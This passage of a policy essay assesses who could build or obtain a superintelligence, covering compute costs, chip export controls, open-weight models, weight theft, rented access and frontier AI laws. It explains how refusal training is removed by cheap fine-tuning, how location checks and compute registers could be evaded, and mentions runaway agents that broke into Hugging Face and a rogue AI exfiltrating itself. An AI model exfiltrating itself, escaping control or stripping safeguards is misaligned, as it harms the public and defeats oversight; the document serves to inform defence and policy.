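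Byrnes answered that an incomplete version might do nothing impressive, so nobody would know that it was worth scaling up. Another reader compared this to copying a steam engine piece by piece, where the copy may not work until the last piece is in. That could happen if researchers were copying the brain. But most AI methods have worked a little before they worked well, and developers with billions of dollars try many ideas at small scale. The large developers would probably reach superintelligence first even with a new kind of algorithm, but their lead might be one year instead of the five or so that the middle row of the table implies.

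### When AI does the research

Most of the rates in the table come from years in which people did nearly all the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge the results. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. According to its second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), the success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October.

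METR estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled, which would make the cost of building a given system fall much faster. As Cotra explains, a model's capabilities depend on the amount of training compute and the quality of the methods. If compute grows at its old rate and the overall pace still doubles, the methods must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. If better methods used to cut the compute needed for a given system by a factor of 3 each year, then at 2.5 times that pace the factor would be 3^2.5, or about 16. The $10 billion system would then cost $10 million after 2.2 years instead of 4.6.

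She also calculates that AI must be speeding up each researcher's labour perhaps tenfold. Labour has to speed up more than the development of new methods does, because new methods also depend on experiments. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is consistent with this, though people are not very good at judging their own productivity.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, counts the contribution of extra compute and lowers AI's share of the speed-up from METR's 80% to under half. His reasoning is that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas has a strong reason to buy more computers to test them on. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling rules out the view that a shortage of compute would stop AI from speeding up research at all, but he still finds it plausible that the shortage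 will limit the speed-up later.

OpenAI's own data are just as hard to interpret. In November its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported in *Perplexity and Intelligence* how well the company's models predict unseen text from OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that the prediction error has been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. AI systems doing research could be the cause. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this kind of training for two years, and that when it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of human research and a lot of unused compute all at once. The post treats this as the default explanation, not as established fact.

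If OpenAI's models got better because of new methods, small actors who learn those methods can reach a given capability with less compute than before. They get no such benefit if the models got better because the company used more compute. Companies try hard to stop others from learning their methods. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

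Automated research also favours those who have the most computers, at least for now, because AI researchers and their experiments both need computing power. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up $23,000 a day in charges for coding agents. At that rate, a year of AI help for one researcher costs $8.4 million, most of the small group's $10 million. Those prices will fall too, but a large company can buy the same help earlier and in far greater amounts. So automated research probably prolongs the leaders' advantage while they keep their methods secret, but it could suddenly cut everyone else's costs if the methods leak.

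### Help is not yet skill

A small group with enough money to build a superintelligence would still need to know how. AI could provide much of that knowledge, but expert help does not automatically make a beginner competent. The best controlled evidence is from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a trial in the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those needed to build a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core set of tasks, which is not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so a modest benefit is possible.

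That trial is a reason to doubt that every new AI assistant turns novices into experts, but it is only weak evidence about who could build a superintelligence. The models tested are now about a year and a half old, and laboratory work depends on manual skills that a chatbot cannot supply. Training an AI system happens almost entirely on computers, where an agent can do the work itself instead of explaining it to a novice.

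The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a more relevant test, in which six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Each could spend up to $10,000, starting from a version that human volunteers had already optimized heavily. METR estimated how much someone could spend on each agent before paying a human became better value, and its estimates ranged from nothing to $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Only the newest two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, were of much use. That was in July 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since. A beginner could hardly have relied on the July agents to invent better methods, but an amateur group would mostly be following a known recipe, which is much easier.

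### Controlling the chips

AI chips are the easiest ingredient for governments to control because they are physical objects that very few companies can make, while algorithms and data are files that anyone can copy. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them.

**Export rules.** Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to China. The rules can slow down a rival state, but not a reckless company in California, and officials can detect violations only if they check where the chips end up. Smugglers use shell companies and resell through third countries. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, most likely about 140,000. Governments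 can also relax the rules. In December 2025 Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip the rules had blocked.

As training methods improve, small leaks in chip export controls become more serious. Suppose that training a superintelligence at first takes a million chips of today's type. If better methods divide the number needed by three each year, training takes about 4,000 of the same chips five years later. If they divide it by ten each year, it takes ten chips. An export rule that lets through 140,000 chips a year would be a real obstacle at the start but almost none after five years.

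**Identity checks by cloud providers.** Someone who cannot buy chips can rent them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies be required to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train large models, but it had not finalized the rule by late 2025. Such a check would catch a customer who rents an enormous cluster under a false or forbidden name, but it would be much worse at catching one who uses a respectable front company, divides the work among several providers or goes to a country without the rule. It also would not identify customers who give their real names but are careless.

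These customers are conspicuous because they spend so much. A cloud provider's executives would know about any customer spending $10 billion on computing. A customer spending $10 million is a fairly ordinary business, and one spending $100,000 would not stand out at all. Under the middle estimate in the table, the cost of a project would fall from $10 billion to $100,000 in under eight years.

The United States briefly had a register of large computing clusters. An executive order of October 2023 required companies to report any cluster able to perform 10^20 calculations a second, equivalent to 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on how one counts their speed. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even without a register, a gigawatt data centre is practically impossible to hide, because it shows up in satellite images, planning documents and electricity contracts.

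A register would have to include far more than the famous laboratories, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably lies outside them. Its threshold would also have to keep falling, because the hypothetical million-chip project would later need only 100,000 chips, about the old American threshold. That would take 2.1 years if a, the factor by which the requirement falls each year, is 3, and one year if a is 10. If officials lowered the threshold every year to match, they would soon have to register thousands of universities and ordinary businesses.

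A developer could also stay under the threshold by using fewer chips for longer, but Epoch AI calculates that training for more than about nine months makes little economic sense, mainly because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Splitting the work among several sites is more promising for an evader. Chips that train a model together normally have to exchange data constantly over very fast connections. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers described a method called DiLoCo, in which eight groups of chips worked mostly separately and exchanged about 500 times less data. The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it in 2024 to train a model called INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. That project was tiny by frontier standards, and the method may not work as well with a million chips. Still, because training can be split between sites, a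 register should count all the chips under one owner's control, not just those in one building.

**Location checks** would help officials find smuggled chips. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a key stored only on that chip. No signal can travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. To evade the check, a smuggler would have to extract the key and put it in a device near the server, or else disconnect the chip. A disconnected chip would stop replying, which would at least alert the authorities that something may be wrong.

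Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software for checking where its chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill American lawmakers proposed in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory. These checks are probably the cheapest way to improve existing export rules, but they don't constrain developers whose chips are where they are allowed to be, including every leading laboratory.

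**Limits built into the chips.** In principle, a chip could be designed not to work in a large cluster, or to stop working unless a regulator renewed its licence every few weeks. This would be the only one of the five measures that directly prevents training instead of helping somebody notice it. It was still a research proposal in 2025, and experience with a simpler limit is discouraging. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, so that miners would leave more of them for gamers. Within weeks the company accidentally published software that removed the limit from one model, and by the following year miners had found ways around the rest. A lock on an AI chip could be much stronger, but a state or a rich company would have far more reason to break it than the miners had.

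Limits would also apply only to new chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If this continues and every chip from now on has a lock, unlocked chips will make up about 6% of total AI computing power in three years. That 6% is all the AI computing power that exists today. If a is 3, three years of better methods would let those chips do what would take at least 27 times as much computing power today.

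Most of these schemes don't cover gaming cards, and people own many millions of them. If Byrnes is right about the hardware, none of the five measures would do much, as he says himself. He thinks it would help only marginally if governments knew where all the giant data centres are and what code they run. He also worries about campaigns against large language models, because researchers working on rival algorithms can present their own, possibly more dangerous, work as the safe alternative.

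Chip controls could also slow the fall in costs itself, which is a different benefit from keeping chips away from particular people. In the model that Tadepalli uses, the speed at which methods improve is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Halving the compute that companies use for research, with labour unchanged, would cut the speed to 73% of what it was (0.5^0.45). If a would otherwise be 3, it becomes about 2.2, and our $10 billion system takes 5.7 years to reach $10 million instead of 4.6. Tadepalli concludes that his findings favour rules that restrict research compute. The extra year is worth having if people use it to prepare. But such a rule would have to cover every important developer, and inspectors would need to tell research apart from serving customers, which happens on the same chips.

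These measures all work best against someone who has to train a superintelligence from scratch. Someone who copies a finished one doesn't need to train it, and running it takes far fewer chips than training one would take.

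## Obtaining one that others have built: open release, theft and rented access

Producing the weights is the expensive part of making an AI model, and copying them costs almost nothing. RAND, a research organization, cites $78 million as the cost of training GPT-4 in its 2024 study of how AI companies could guard their weights. A thief with a copy could have run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $78 million would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief would also have needed the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, but RAND thinks it might be possible to infer that from the weights.

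Someone who wants to launch a superintelligence could wait for a large company to build one, then download it, steal it or rent access to it. The barriers are the company's decision not to release the model openly, its security and its checks on customers.

### How far open models trail

The best open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by between four and ten months. Epoch AI put the average lag between January and May at four months on its general capability index. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June, was about as capable overall as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, found a lag in hacking of 4 to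 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025.

The lag looks longer on tests that developers cannot see. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, since a developer can tune a model to public questions, even without meaning to.

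Open models can also gain a particular ability suddenly. In July, American and British government testers gave the open model Kimi K3 41 hacking tasks, and it did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. A month later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that it scored 54.4% on the same benchmark, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed GLM-5.3 as 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in hacking.

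If this pattern continued up to superintelligence, a free download would be available less than a year after the first one was built. With the 1 in 10,000 yearly launch probability from the earlier example, the expected number of rogue launches by five laboratories during a six-month lag is 0.00025. Once 10,000 groups can run a published copy, the expected number rises to one a year.

Nobody knows whether the pattern will continue that far. These comparisons cover only released models, and the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. If AI has doubled the pace of research at those laboratories, a four-month lag now represents about twice as much progress as it used to.

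### What it takes to run one

According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, which are essentially its weights. At one byte each, they take up 744 gigabytes, so ten H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can just about hold the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz, and would need at least 35 chips. Many universities and medium-sized companies own that many, and other people can rent them. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would roughly halve the number of chips needed, usually with some loss of quality.

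Hobbyists have to settle for smaller models that can run on a consumer graphics card. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best of these trailed the frontier by a year or less. Open models are also cheap to use. AISI had models attempt a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. At advertised prices, one long attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

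A superintelligence might need far more than 35 chips, and someone with few chips could run only a few copies. But a system that can earn or steal money can rent more chips, so it might grow from a small start.

### Who uses open models, and why nobody can recall them

Ordinary businesses are among the main users. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee reported that American companies, from start-ups to the Fortune 500, increasingly use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and competitive with the leading American systems. The examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer service, coding and taking inventory. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House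 Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Airbnb's assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen models, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb runs it on servers in the United States and has no contract with a Chinese developer.

The committees are mainly worried about dependence on China, and Airbnb's use of Qwen does not resemble launching a rogue AI, but their point about tracing models is relevant here. A company can download a model once, alter it, rename it and build it into a product, and whoever buys the product may never learn where the model came from. If researchers found that a published model was dangerous, its developer could not count or delete the copies, including any that criminals had. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that whoever breached several South Korean banks this autumn used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek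 model.

### Safeguards that come with the download

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A company that only rents out access can also filter requests, watch for misuse and ban customers. Someone who has the weights can leave out the filters and train the model a little more until it stops refusing. The House committee says this training costs a few thousand dollars in computing for GLM-5.3. AISI's testers found that the safeguards in recent open models barely hindered them.

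Refusals are easy to remove because refusal training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who described the effect of such training as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

One remedy is to make the safeguards resist further training. In circuit breaking, developers show the model dangerous text and adjust the model until its internal signals for that text no longer resemble the original ones, while its signals for harmless text stay the same. A variant also disturbs these signals during training to provoke bad behaviour, so that the model learns to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues report that people can consistently undo existing methods of this sort within several hundred steps of retraining, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Circuit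 breaking also wore off quickly when they retrained a model on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a company that adapts such a model to its own documents could remove the safeguard by accident.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models from the start by filtering their training data. They trained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. A program searched every document for a list of technical terms connected with biological threats and flagged the roughly 8% that contained at least two. The stricter filter removed all of these. In the last phase of training, a milder filter kept the flagged documents that a small AI classifier labelled harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

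The researchers then attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out of their original training data. This took 10,000 steps, or about 17 hours on two chips. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by earlier methods, and they did no worse in unrelated subjects. The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions on biology that is weapons-related but harmless in itself, and the models were far weaker than the best of their day.

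The filtered models could still use dangerous knowledge, and did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence withstood retraining combined with supplied passages. The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, which worked no better than filtering and often made the filtered models more knowledgeable. They admit that anyone who can retrain a model for 100 steps can probably manage a few thousand more. Good retraining material may be harder to get, since a harmless dataset of this kind and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make.

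Filtering training data is useful against a person who wants help with a pathogen, but it would do little to make a published superintelligence safe. Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. A superintelligence would be dangerous because it could plan, program and do research, and a developer who filtered out those abilities would no longer have a superintelligence to publish. The superintelligence could also look up the missing facts or rediscover them. Anthropic did not train its model Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The model's hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously, abilities that customers pay for.

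### Stealing the weights

Even if every developer keeps its weights secret, one successful theft is enough. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. After consulting over 30 experts, it listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels, each based on the kinds of attackers it should usually stop.

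| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login and standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, and two independent layers of security |
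| SL4 | Most operations by the leading state-backed hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, and eight layers |

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve Security Level 5 (SL5) and that some of the work might take years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out a first version of the requirements for data centres, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level.

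The leading laboratories don't say publicly which security level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and weights. The speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, though laboratories would probably cut back on this. Any laboratory that allows it falls short of RAND's benchmark for SL2.

A cult or a criminal gang would probably fail against a laboratory that really had SL3. A major state might succeed, as Lifland and colleagues think China might, but it would then have to guard its own copy. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, so even if a careful government stole the weights, a careless group could still end up with them.

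The size of the weights helps defenders somewhat. If a model fills two terabytes and the hardware lets only one megabyte a second leave the data centre, a thief using the whole connection would need 23 days to send the file out. But a company with millions of customers may have to send much more than a megabyte a second just to answer them. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits incredibly useful, while others thought them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

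The training recipe is harder to protect than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that someone can pass on an important one in a short conversation. A stolen recipe is less immediately useful than stolen weights because the thief still has to pay for training, but that cost falls every year.

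### Insiders

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a serious threat, and SL2 doesn't cover them. At SL3 a company cuts the number of people with access to the weights, monitors how they use them and requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions. Some experts insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access. Others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or unworkable.

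Employees might steal weights for money, out of resentment, out of conviction, or because someone is blackmailing them. For example, a researcher who believes that AI should succeed humanity might put the weights online for free.

RAND's levels are about copying, but an employee with permission to start a system could launch it on the company's own computers without stealing anything. It would have far more chips there than any thief could provide. Encryption would do little to prevent this. A rule that two or more people must approve every launch would work better, provided that the software enforces it.

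AI agents are insiders too. multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists a rogue AI copying itself out of the laboratory as one of the dangers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had first taken control of one of OpenAI's internal services. RAND designed its security levels to stop human attackers, but a superintelligence might be a more capable attacker than any state, and it would start from inside the laboratory.

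### Renting access

A customer who rents access sends requests over the internet, while the weights stay on the provider's computers. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that even this kind of access was too risky to offer the public for Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave access only to the members of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 other organizations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. In an Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say that the members found over 10,000 flaws in critical software. Their head start lasted about five months, until GLM-5.3 gave anyone comparable abilities.

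This is called staged release. Anthropic next sold one model in two forms. In June it made Claude Fable 5 available to everybody. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that filters catch requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology and pass them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without some of those safeguards, and only organizations that Anthropic has vetted can use it. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company made Fable's filters "deliberately more conservative" at first and accepted that they would divert some legitimate work. It kept the same division when it released version 5.2 in November.

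Filters work much better if the provider also bans people. Suppose that 1,000 people each try 100 times to get something dangerous past a filter that misses one attempt in 10,000. About ten attempts will succeed. If the provider bans each person after five attempts, the expected number falls to 0.5. A provider can't do this to someone who has downloaded a copy of the model. These figures hold only if banned people can't come back under another name and every attempt is equally likely to work. In reality, people learn from their failures.

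Identity checks are meant to stop people from coming back, but determined organizations have got around them. The House committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American models, then used them to reproduce the models' abilities. Rented access can therefore let an organization copy a model without obtaining its weights. The copy may be worse than the original, but no provider controls it.

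Vetting also says more about a customer's intentions than about their competence, as the UK AI Security Institute's accident with Mythos 5 showed.

A filter could also miss the launch of a rogue AI because the request might not mention a dangerous subject such as germs or hacking. For example, someone could ask a superintelligence to make a company as large as possible and never let anyone shut it down. To catch that, a provider would have to watch what the system does over days or weeks and judge what its plans would lead to.

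Despite these weaknesses, rented access is the easiest route to close in an emergency. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Mythos and Fable 5 on national security grounds, according to the Miami Herald. By contrast, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the next day, and no government can recall every downloaded copy. But a provider can switch off a superintelligence only while it stays on the provider's computers, so control over rented access depends on the security of the weights.

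### The case for publishing

Keeping the strongest models private gives a few companies a great deal of power. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper as saying that a private company now had powerful ways to attack almost every well-known software project. The article adds that this gives thieves a stronger reason to steal Anthropic's weights.

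Published weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims and study how a model works. AISI calls open release a persistent risk for models with dangerous abilities, but says some of its own safety research requires access to weights. Hospitals and banks can run an open model without sending private data to anyone, and no company can take it away from them.

Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls that overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. They could both be right, since Hugging Face has many engineers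 who know how to use these models and most hospitals do not.

*Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024), a talk based on research Richard Ngo did at OpenAI, makes a different argument for openness. Ngo says that armed forces have probably built most of the worst bioweapons, although people usually imagine terrorists using an open model to make one. He also says that states will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes it. If states are the main danger, publication gives them little and helps everyone else defend themselves. He would rather classify threats by the size of the group than by whether a human or an AI is in charge, because people who fear small groups worry about spreading AI too widely, while people who fear large ones worry about concentrating it.

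Ngo's argument is strong for weapons that a well-equipped public can defend against, such as a germ for which open models might help design a vaccine, but weaker for a superintelligence that nobody can stop. Publication would not make any state less likely to launch one, and it would enable small groups to launch one that otherwise could not. Openness would reduce the danger only if the extra defenders prevented more catastrophes than the extra launchers caused.

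### Where supporters might stop

People can support publishing today's models without believing that developers should publish everything. Papadatos says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", but people disagree about which ones are dangerous enough. Z.ai at first held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk of cyberattacks. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay. Z.ai said it had added several layers of protection.

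The weights were public by late September. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from the comparison, but the result fits what AISI found with earlier open models.

A supporter of openness could reasonably say that a delay is enough, because a model does less harm if it finds a software flaw six months after the company has fixed it. This depends on the fix reaching users first. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. With a superintelligence, a delay would help only if defenders used the time to build something that could contain any copy, whatever goal its owner gave it. If they failed,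 the argument that openness helps defence would be a reason not to publish.

The limit would have to come well before superintelligence. Testers can miss some of a model's abilities, and AISI says its own methods probably underestimate open models slightly. Users also find ways to get more out of a model after its release. And publishing a model that could do AI research by itself would help anyone with enough chips build a more powerful one.

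A limit on open release also has to bind every developer near the frontier, because one release is enough and, under the unilateralist's curse, the least worried developer decides. Commercial and national interests could lead that developer to release its models or withhold them. According to the House committee, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", but Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If it does, the most capable open releases could stop before supporters of open release agree on where the limit should be.

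## What the law requires of developers before they launch

A law can bind a developer that would ignore a voluntary limit on open release. By December 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed laws on the most powerful AI models, and members of the US Congress had proposed stronger ones. Nearly all of these rules apply to organizations that use enormous amounts of computing power. They could restrain a careless company, but they mostly wouldn't cover a small group with a cheap system, and they would do very little to stop a person who wants to cause a catastrophe.

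### The laws in force

The EU's AI Act covers any company in the world that puts a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) on the European market. If training took more than 10^25 calculations, the Act presumes the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

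A developer that never sold its superintelligence might escape these duties, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers think the exemption covers such testing. But the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that agents breaking into real companies were being tested in those conditions, even if nobody had intended it.

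The Act also barely regulates people who modify a downloaded model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, they generally take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training GLM-5.3 to stop refusing dangerous requests costs a few thousand dollars and uses far less computing power than that.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish a report on each new model they deploy and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send officials a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Only these larger developers face fines, of up to $1 million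 per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar thresholds and requires incident reports within 72 hours. In May, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, a bill on the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Neither California's law nor New York's lets officials block a model. Both laws also define incidents narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the definitions generally require actual harm, such as death or injury, but also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. In California, losing control of a model counts only if somebody is killed or injured. That helps explain why Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought such laws would not have covered OpenAI's runaway agents.

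### What lawmakers have proposed

Three bills in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

Jay Obernolte's office announced the FRONTIER Act as a bipartisan bill in July (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Lori Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte formally signing on. The revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

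The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three tiers of requirements. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 calculations must report incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also register, publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" one, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must hire a licensed outside organization to assess its precautions at least every six months. The Commerce Secretary could suspend any frontier developer's work on a model, including its internal use, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

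Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The government already does something like this without a dedicated law. ARI (2026), a policy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In June the administration had used export rules against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Ted Lieu's office called this use of the rules awkward while promoting a bill to require a kill switch. The White House's SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

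Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. These powers would in effect let it ban fully automated research. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Sara Jacobs's office calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections.

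Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but most of it would take effect only 18 months after passage, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. AI may well beat top experts at virtually everything before then, according to Lifland and colleagues' forecast. The government could issue emergency orders almost at once, but until the rest of the law took effect, it could stop a dangerous model only if it found out about the model some other way.

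None of these bills is close to becoming law. Other bills would go further, including Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in September that senators did not expect any of the Senate's proposals to advance.

China's draft export controls, as AsiaOne described them in October 2026, cover 23 AI technologies and the overseas deployment of restricted models. They exempt technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and would give new open-source exports a simpler licence. Because the rules concern exports, a Chinese laboratory could carelessly launch a superintelligence at home without falling under them. A foreign cult could also use weights that a Chinese company had already published.

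| Rule | Careless company | Small group with a cheap system | Malicious individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, once its model is on the market; disputed before that | Only if the Commission learns of the model | Only by making developers guard their weights |
| SB 53 and RAISE | It must report, but officials cannot block it | No, below 10^26 calculations | Hardly at all |
| FRONTIER, July version | Yes, including internal use | No, below 10^26 calculations | Only through security plans and blocked releases |
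| MONITOR | Yes, at release | Only if officials know of the model | Only by blocking releases |
| SAFE | Yes, including internal use | Only if officials know of the model | Only by blocking releases |
| China's draft controls | Only if it exports | No, if it uses published technology | No, if they use published technology |

### How a cheap system gets under the threshold

Lawmakers use computing power as a threshold because a developer knows before training begins how much it will use, while nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. The threshold also exempts nearly every business, since 10^26 calculations cost about $67 million at the 2025 price quoted earlier.

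A fixed threshold covers fewer systems as training methods improve. Suppose the first superintelligence takes 10^28 calculations to train. If better methods then divide that requirement by 3 each year, the American threshold of 10^26 stops covering new copies after 4.2 years, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 after 6.3 years. If they divide it by 10 each year, these times fall to 2 and 3 years. If Byrnes is right that one gaming card is enough, the thresholds would never have applied, because such a card performs at most about 10^22 calculations in a year, a thousandth of the EU's threshold.

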